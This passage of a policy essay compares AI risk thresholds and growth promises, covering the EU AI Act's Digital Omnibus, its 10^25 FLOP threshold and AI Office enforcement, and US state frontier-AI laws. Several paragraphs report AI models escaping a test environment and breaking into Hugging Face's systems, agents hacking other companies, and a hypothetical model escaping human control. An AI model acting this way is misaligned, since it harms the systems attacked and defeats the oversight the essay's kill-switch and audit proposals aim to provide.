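| European Union | €200 billion of public and private investment in AI | February 2025 | European Commission, InvestAI |
| United States | $500 billion of investment in data centres over four years | January 2025 | Stargate companies |
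| China | New AI devices and agents in use at a rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | August 2025 | State Council, "AI Plus" |
| India | Annual growth 1.3 percentage points higher by 2035 | June 2018 | NITI Aayog, using an Accenture estimate |
| South Korea | Economic gains of up to 455 trillion won by 2030 | December 2019 | National AI strategy |

Only the British, Indian and South Korean figures are promises of extra output. The Indian and South Korean ones predate ChatGPT. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI. The EU and American figures are amounts to spend, as are more recent Indian announcements. Oneindia's *New Delhi Declaration On AI Adopted* (2026) reports more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments at the Delhi summit. An investment pledge states a cost, though it sounds like a growth promise, and the benefit depends on what people later do with the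 data centres.

Economists disagree widely about that benefit. In a 2024 paper, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American output by only about 1% over ten years, or roughly 0.1 points a year. He assumed that companies could profitably automate about 5% of tasks by then, and relied on studies of early chatbots. Models have since improved so much that his figure is probably too low. Economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed G7 economies, such as Britain and the United States. In 2023, Goldman Sachs had suggested about 1.5 points for the United States. The British government therefore chose a number at the top of the range, and qualified it with "up to" and the condition that the country fully embraces AI.

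The choice of growth estimate matters if anyone uses it to justify risk. Under Jones's break-even rule, with a year of life worth six years of consumption, 1.5 extra percentage points of growth would justify a yearly extinction risk of one in 400, while Acemoglu's 0.1 points would justify a risk of one in 6,000.

### Building data centres and using AI

Recent growth in the United States seems, at first sight, to fit the promise that AI will bring economic growth. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because of investment in AI. The 4.3% is an annualised rate, so output grew by about 1.1% in three months and would grow by 4.3% if it continued at that pace for a year. The rate in the previous quarter was 2.2%.

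Productivity, or output per hour of work, was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That figure covers a year, while the 4.3% that people sometimes compare it with covers a single quarter. Quarterly productivity growth was 3.6% at an annualised rate, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The bureau published that figure before GDP was revised up.

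In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annualised 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6% (Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But much of the equipment comes from Asia. When a company buys $10 million worth of imported servers, investment and imports both rise by $10 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP doesn't change.

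Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, shows that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports that analysts at the firm Euler put the subtraction at about 1.5 percentage points and think companies bought early to avoid a tariff due in December. Its headline, that these imports lowered US growth, is misleading because the same servers also count as investment, which adds to GDP.

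Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres, which does take place in America. Niu (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, lists components of the revised figures that give a rough idea of its size. Business construction of all kinds supplied 1.8 points of the 16.1% growth in business investment. Business investment is around 14% of GDP, so this construction added about a quarter of a point to GDP growth. Data centres may have added more than this, because other construction was shrinking. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that other construction has fallen since early 2025 and that some businesses cannot find construction workers, so part of the data-centre boom has displaced other building.

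On these figures, building and equipping data centres directly accounts for perhaps a few tenths of a point of the 4.3%. Some estimates are much higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The gap is about the size one would expect if he did not subtract the imports.

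Most of the rest of the growth came from consumer spending, which grew at a rate of 4.2%. It makes up about 68% of the economy, so it accounts for nearly 3 percentage points of growth before subtracting imported goods. Baker attributes its strength to rising share prices, which AI has driven. If he is right, some of the growth comes from the promise of AI itself, because investors expect it to be very profitable, which raises share prices and leads shareholders to spend more. Share prices and spending would fall if investors changed their minds, whether or not the technology worked.

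Growth from using AI should show up mainly as higher productivity. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year, which is about the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years. That is some 0.6 points above the average between 2007 and 2019, but AI probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the improvement began before many companies used it. But companies often need years to reorganise around a new technology, and GDP misses many of the benefits people get from free chatbots. The data don't yet show a large effect from AI, though they can't rule out one that is still to come.

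When governments decide how much AI risk to accept, they should count growth from using AI rather than from building data centres, because Jones's rule concerns consumption and data centre spending is investment. Even a generous estimate of 0.6 points of growth would justify a yearly extinction risk of no more than one in 1,000, and that growth came from models that companies have already released. A regulator deciding whether to allow a more dangerous model should count only the growth that the new model would add. The 1.5 points that Britain's government has promised depend largely on ordinary firms and public offices adopting AI, much of which they could do with existing models. Britain might therefore lose only a small part of that growth by setting a strict risk threshold for the next frontier model.

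## Did the push for competitiveness change the European Union's thresholds?

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned the EU in an official report that its economy was falling dangerously behind. Comparing the 2024 Act with the version in force since July 2026 shows how the resulting push for competitiveness affected the law.

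### A list of uses and a number

Apart from a few outright bans, the Act sets two limits, one of which is the list of high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, these include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people remotely by their faces. They also include safety parts in transport networks and surgical robots. Developers of such systems must manage the risks, check their training data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. The size of the model is irrelevant, so the list covers a small program that ranks CVs but not a frontier model that only writes poems.

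The other limit applies to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The threshold mainly determines who must prove whether a model poses systemic risk. A developer whose model passes 10^25 must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. For a model below the threshold, the Commission must show that the risk exists, based on the model's abilities or the number of people it reaches. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law by issuing a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European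 Parliament or the member states' governments object.

### The dispute of 2023

The rules for general-purpose models almost didn't make it into the Act. In June 2023 Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of all such models, and by October negotiators were moving towards heavier duties for the largest ones. In November France, Germany and Italy objected to the whole approach. In a joint paper, Kraus recounts, they argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

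France was mainly concerned about Mistral. Cédric O, the co-founder who warned that the Act could kill the company, had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs and a founding member of his party. Germany had its own contender, Aleph Alpha, which announced a funding round of about $500 million that same month. Neither company had yet added much to national output, so the three governments were protecting the prospect of future growth.

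France, Germany and Italy failed to keep general-purpose models free of binding rules. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 placed binding duties on every such model, such as documenting how it works and respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open models. It added systemic-risk duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The idea of heavier duties for the largest models predated the three governments' objection, so the objection can't fully explain it. But the threshold suited them, because at the time probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's largest Gemini model exceeded it, and the models of the French company Mistral were far below.

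Macron still complained, days after the deal, that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. In February 2024, weeks after the governments had endorsed the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of Parliament were furious, because they had spent months hearing that looser rules would help Europe become independent of American firms. Later that year, Aleph Alpha largely gave up competing to build large models.

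### From the Draghi report to the Omnibus

In his report of September 2024, Draghi blamed much of Europe's weak productivity on its failure in digital technology. He called for extra investment of €750–800 billion a year and criticised overlapping digital rules, including the AI Act. A year later he asked the EU to pause the next stage of the Act, which covers high-risk systems, until it better understood the drawbacks.

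By then the Commission had changed course. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In some cases, a court could have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm, which a victim can rarely prove from outside the company. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Competitiveness probably played a part, but the directive had opponents before the American election that people often blame for Europe's change of mood. Kraus notes that France was already questioning it.

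The directive had never become law, so withdrawing it removed no existing protection. The EU had also just revised its rules on defective products to cover software. But a company that expects to pay less after an accident has less reason to prevent one, as with the liability cap for American nuclear plants.

The larger change was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), presented them as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten burdens. The Commission published it on 19 November 2025. The day before, at a summit in Berlin, Macron had announced a joint Franco-German call to delay the high-risk rules by a year so that companies could innovate faster (Collymore, *Macron and Merz are calling for a 12-month delay*). That announcement came too late to shape the proposal, but Sweden's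 prime minister had called for a pause months earlier.

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million, or less than one euro per EU resident. Supporters would reply that this estimate leaves out the real gain, which is the products that companies would otherwise not have built. The Commission did not estimate how much more harm the changes would allow. It carried out no impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare.

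### What the Omnibus changed

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the member states' governments approved it on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The law firm Cooley sets out the new dates.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
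| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one supervised test programme ("sandbox") in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Cooley also lists a deadline extension from 2026 to 2030 for systems that public authorities use, but the original Act already gave older such systems until 2030.

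The delay permanently exempts some systems from the high-risk duties, which do not apply to a system that was on sale before the starting date unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law, makes clear that this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A company that launches a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could still be selling it to private employers in 2032 without ever having met the requirements. Many products will lose the exemption sooner because software changes often, but the exemption also gives developers a reason not to improve old systems.

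The Omnibus also narrowed the scope of the rules. A feature that only assists the user or improves performance no longer counts as a safety part of a product if its failure would endanger nobody. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules. According to *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law*, Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had made this a priority because he wanted Germany's older industries to use AI freely. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so the article is not quite right to conclude that these companies will face only the existing rules for their sector. If the Commission does this properly, manufacturers will be regulated under a different law that is not much weaker.

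Some duties became lighter. Employers used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The simpler paperwork once reserved for small businesses now extends to companies with up to about 750 employees.

Parliament and the governments rejected some of the Commission's proposals. Under the Act, a developer may decide that its system is not really high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, but must then enter it in a public database. The Commission proposed abolishing that entry, but they kept a shorter version, so outsiders can still see who has claimed the exemption. They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias.

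The EU also tightened its rules by adding a ban. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell an AI system in the EU that is meant to make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, so it affects large companies as well as obscure apps. But it is weak evidence of what the EU would do when growth is at stake, because nobody was promising economic growth from such images.

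The systemic-risk threshold, the duties on general-purpose models and the earlier bans all stayed as they were.

### Were missing standards the real reason?

The official explanation for the new dates is that the technical standards were not ready. Standards turn a vague legal duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into tests that a company can run, and the law presumes that a company that follows them complies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

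National governments were late too. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision. Thousands of companies would have faced duties they could not be sure how to meet, with nobody to ask in most countries. That was a good reason for some delay, apart from any argument about growth.

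The missing standards justify the delay that the EU chose less well than the one the Commission proposed. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started soon after the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The final law made those deadlines fixed start dates, so the duties won't start sooner even if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the missing standards don't explain why the EU chose them.

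The EU had also shown that it could apply AI rules before standards were ready. Duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, although no standards for them existed and the Commission has still not requested any. Developers could follow a code of practice instead, and they had a year before the Commission could fine them. The EU could have treated high-risk systems the same way. One objection is that a few dozen well-funded developers can cope with legal uncertainty better than thousands of small firms can.

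The lack of standards cannot explain the narrower scope or the lighter duties, which the Commission and the lawmakers justified by citing burdens, costs and innovation. American pressure may also have played a part, since the Trump administration has lobbied against the Act, but the chancellor who wanted an exemption for his country's machine builders had domestic reasons to seek it. The most likely explanation is that missing standards caused most of the delay, while the push for competitiveness led to the rest of the loosening and made the delay easier to agree on.

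Critics disagree about whether the changes matter. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence, summarises a *New York Times* investigation. After more than 20 interviews, the newspaper concluded that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act and turned a supposed blueprint into a cautionary tale. By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus did not fix this. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave Brussels more time.

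Raposo is mostly right about the text, since a company that launches a new hiring system in 2028 will face nearly the same duties that the Act set out in 2024. But the changes are more than cosmetic for people whose job applications go through a system that was on sale before the new date. They lose the protection of those duties for at least 16 months, and possibly for as long as the employer keeps the software.

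### The number that stayed

The systemic-risk threshold came under the same pressure. In January 2025 France asked the Commission to update it by that August, when the duties on general-purpose models would begin, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By July Germany was pressing for a higher number as well. Both governments wanted to reduce the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Some industry lobbyists asked for a threshold of 10^26.

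Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has warned for years about its catastrophic risks, so it is very unlikely that his aim was to reduce Mistral's paperwork.

The technical case for a higher threshold rests on the Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act's thresholds are meant to be strong predictors of these capabilities. In 2023 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced. By 2026 many such models were ordinary, so the presumption that they had high-impact capabilities was often false, and a regulator with few staff would spend time on the wrong models. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, adds that a threshold based on computation may quickly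 become a poor stand-in for risk as techniques change.

The Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, but an older model does not become safer when better ones appear. The Act also lists better algorithms as a reason to revise the threshold. They are a reason to lower it, because developers can now get the same ability from less computation. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would not have covered them. The Commission could have designated them individually, but it would have had to justify each designation.

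It is hard to say how many models exceed the threshold. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives more than 30, citing Epoch AI, while a page published on the same site in April gives 12 "notable" ones. The two pages probably count different sets of models, so the gap does not show that the number more than doubled in a month. Neither figure is official, and both are likely to be too low, since developers often keep their training computation secret. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April 2026 observers expected tens more models to exceed the threshold within months.

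At that point the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, and it does not appear to have announced an update since. In July 2025 Bertuzzi had reported that it was planning one and preferred to keep it separate from the wider simplification of digital rules. The Commission left the threshold unchanged even though two of the EU's most powerful governments had asked for a higher one on economic grounds, respected experts had given them a technical argument, and the Commission could have acted without a new law.

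The EU left its threshold of 10^25 FLOP unchanged, which is the best evidence in the European case against the idea that a promise of growth reliably loosens a threshold. Inertia may be part of the explanation, because the EU would have had to choose a new number and defend it. Another part may be that a higher threshold would have helped Mistral and a few others, but also every large American developer whose models fell below it. Most companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese, and Europe's hopes of growth depend far more on ordinary firms using AI. The high-risk rules apply to that use, so relaxing them had many supporters in Europe.

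### New powers and about forty people

On 2 August 2026, as planned, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, request access to models and test them, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to answer a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The EU postponed the high-risk rules but not these powers, which suggests that competitiveness had not become its overriding aim.

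The AI Office acted quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models above the threshold, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in the autumn the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed afterwards.

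In one of those incidents, in July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Office could act. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company's blog post.

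The Office is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 by October. That is roughly one person for each model above the threshold, on the higher of the two counts. The Omnibus also made the Office responsible for supervising many AI systems that developers build on their own models. The Commission estimated that its new tasks under the proposal would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other jobs. Under the final law, the Commission should provide enough people and money, but later budgets will set the amount. Axel Voss, a conservative member of Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

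The staff shortage limits what the unchanged threshold can achieve, but it isn't a concession to growth, because nobody cut the staff to please the industry. In November, several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to let the Office check what developers tell it, because the strictest duties depend largely on the companies' own declarations. These include how much computation they used in training. A developer that reported slightly less than 10^25 FLOP would escape the presumption, and a staff of forty would have trouble proving that the figure was wrong.

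## Did fear of losing the AI industry change thresholds in the United States?

The United States has no general AI law. Its limits on frontier models have come from presidential orders, which the next president can cancel, and from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. All three state laws use a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Like the EU's, this threshold has not changed since it was first written down, but the duties attached to it have changed a great deal.

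### The federal reporting rule

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the federal government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. The order did not restrict what the company could build or release. No known model had used that much computation at the time, so the rule concerned the next generation of models.

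President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so growth was only one of their stated motives. The revocation left the federal government with no limit, but most state bills still use the order's threshold as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

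### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wanted to go much further than Biden. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Developers would have needed a way to shut down a model completely before they began training it. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly outside audit from 2026.

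Under the bill, a violation that caused harm could have cost the developer up to 10% of what it spent on computation to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $10 million. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check whether their customers meant to train a covered model. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

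Opponents of the bill warned that California would lose its AI industry. The software trade group SIIA (2024), writing with the Consumer Technology Association, predicted that the bill would "inevitably lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, called high-tech innovation "the economic engine that drives California's prosperity" in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, and pointed out that Meta had just withheld some models from Europe (letter reprinted in Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*).

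Lofgren's first fear was less well founded than her second. Wiener replied to such warnings that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. A company that moved its head office to Texas would still have been covered unless it gave up its Californian customers.

Members of Congress had other objections too. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California told Newsom that developers of open-source models could not fully control what people did with them. Lofgren also wanted the rules to be federal and based on empirical data, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

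Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and later warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". But most of the message concerned the bill's design. Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In a response published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

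### SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. Comparing it with SB 1047 gives some idea of which of his objections mattered. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reserved most duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and did not consider where people used the models. Two of Newsom's criticisms of SB 1047 therefore applied at least as strongly to SB 53.

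Newsom had better evidence by the time he signed SB 53, because a group of experts he appointed after the veto had published its advice. Apart from that, the main difference was that SB 53 required much less of companies than the bill he vetoed. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The burden on companies therefore probably influenced the veto more than the choice of threshold did.

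SB 53 became weaker on its way through the legislature. In July 2025 it still required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the later cuts and says lawmakers made them "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and required developers to report some kinds of incident only if harm resulted. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

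The experts' advice cannot explain these cuts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favoured independent evaluation. It also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, because small companies such as the Chinese firm DeepSeek can build powerful and potentially risky models.

Concern for the growth of small companies better explains the revenue threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added the original $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening startups. California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the $500 million version, arguing that the law should also cover small developers of dangerous models. Some of their members are large companies, which would gain if smaller rivals had the same duties. The groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork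 error, though that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

In the objections that the committee quotes, these groups raise concerns about costs, trade secrets and penalties but do not threaten to leave. Fear of losing the industry was more prominent in the debate over SB 1047.

Not every company wanted a weak law. Anthropic supported SB 53, partly because without it developers might feel growing pressure to cut back their safety programs to compete. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derived the same argument for a common rule from their model of firms racing each other.

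There are also reasonable arguments for starting with transparency. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that regulating a fast-changing technology early may entrench the wrong policies, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that disclosure is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This reasoning justifies leaving out SB 1047's technical requirements, but not dropping its audits, which would have produced more evidence.

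### The state texts compared

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (signed 2025) | RAISE Act, New York, as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | SB 315, Illinois (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost or revenue | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Training cost over $100 million; distilled models from $5 million | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Revenue over $500 million for full duties |
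| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | In an early draft only | None | Yearly from 2028 |
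| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Most of the terms for New York and Illinois come from the accounting firm KPMG's guide *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). CSIS gives 15 days for incident reports in Illinois, but KPMG updated its guide later. All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

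The largest loosening was dropping the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. That ban set a risk threshold, though not a numerical one. The three enacted laws define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but they only require developers to explain how they deal with any "foreseeable and material" risk of one. A developer that considered a 5% chance of catastrophe acceptable could say so in its framework, follow the framework, and comply.

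New York made one threshold stricter by lowering its bar for catastrophic harm from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50, so the law will cover smaller disasters. This matters less than it seems, because a model that could help kill 50 people could often help kill 100.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The New York bill was stricter, and it also covered distilled models that cost as little as $5 million to train. CSIS links that provision to the release of DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025.

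Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that would bring it close to California's law, and the legislature passed those changes the following March. They cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the protections for whistleblowers and the rule on distilled models. They also based the threshold on a developer's revenue instead of its training costs. As a result, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the most powerful models in the world and still avoid most of the duties, which the cost threshold would have prevented.

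Hochul had a reason besides growth to make these changes, because companies can comply with two laws more easily if they are similar. But New York could have matched California's revenue threshold and still kept its higher fines, as it kept its 72-hour deadline. Federal pressure may also have contributed, since Trump had signed an order against state AI laws earlier that December.

Illinois adopted the same thresholds in July 2026 and brought back mandatory audits. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks only whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework. A company with a lax framework could still pass, but an outsider would have verified that it did what it promised.

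No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state's legislators had less reason to worry about driving one away. That fits the idea that fear of losing the industry weakened the laws in California and New York. But Illinois legislators may also have been influenced by concern about frontier models, which was rising at the time, even in the White House. In April 2026 Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software flaws without human help. One state is not enough evidence to tell which explanation matters more.

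California has since reconsidered the shutdown duty too. In June 2026 CSIS judged that the "kill switch" had lost support. Three months later, after reports of AI agents hacking other companies, Newsom used *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to ask state officials to study a kill switch and auditors based inside AI companies. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his administration went further and recommended mandatory outside oversight and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature has yet to act on these proposals.

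Newsom repeated in the September order that 32 of the top 50 AI companies were in California. In 2024 he had used that figure to introduce a veto, but now he used it to argue that growth and regulation were "fully compatible". The identical number suggests that he was reusing an old count, so it is poor evidence that SB 53 drove nobody away. It does show that the size of an industry does little by itself to determine policy, because Newsom cited the figure when he rejected a shutdown duty and, after a series of alarming incidents, cited it again when he reopened the question.

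### Preemption

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, mostly on the grounds that their rules hold back American innovation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the promise of growth did not persuade even the president's own party to go without state AI laws for a decade.

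Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they distribute money for AI. A state that regulated for safety could therefore lose investment even if no company left. But the plan also tells the government to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and CSIS finds that the state bills share several of the plan's aims, such as research on controlling AI.

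In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, is part of the same effort. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them with something similar, the whole country would again have no binding limit on frontier models.

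Supporters of preemption have a fair point that fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. The argument is weaker for frontier models because the three state laws are nearly the same, and a large developer that met the strictest term of each would comply with all of them. California already lets developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

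So far the pressure has had less effect than one might expect. Illinois added audits after Trump's order, and in August 2026 KPMG found it unclear whether the federal government would challenge any of the three laws. In June 2026 the federal government introduced a voluntary testing scheme and issued an export-control directive against two Anthropic models, both in response to security concerns. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by the November 2026 elections, and two weeks later Newsom cited that failure as a reason for stricter rules in California. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, days before the new Congress meets.

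### How 10^26 became a weaker limit

The threshold has also loosened because it stayed at 10^26 while the computation needed for a given ability fell. If that computation fell by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, lawmakers would have had to lower the threshold to a twenty-seventh of 10^26 within three years of Biden's order to keep covering the same abilities.

The best evidence of drift is Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 stayed within 10^26 FLOP. backslashN reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. California's law also counts later training, so the figure can fairly be compared with the law's threshold.

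The most useful parts of that law don't apply to models below the threshold. A developer can release one without publishing a summary of its catastrophic risks. If such a model escaped human control and somebody died, California would encourage the developer to report the incident but not require it. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its models, but for those below the threshold it does so voluntarily, and a competitor could decide not to.

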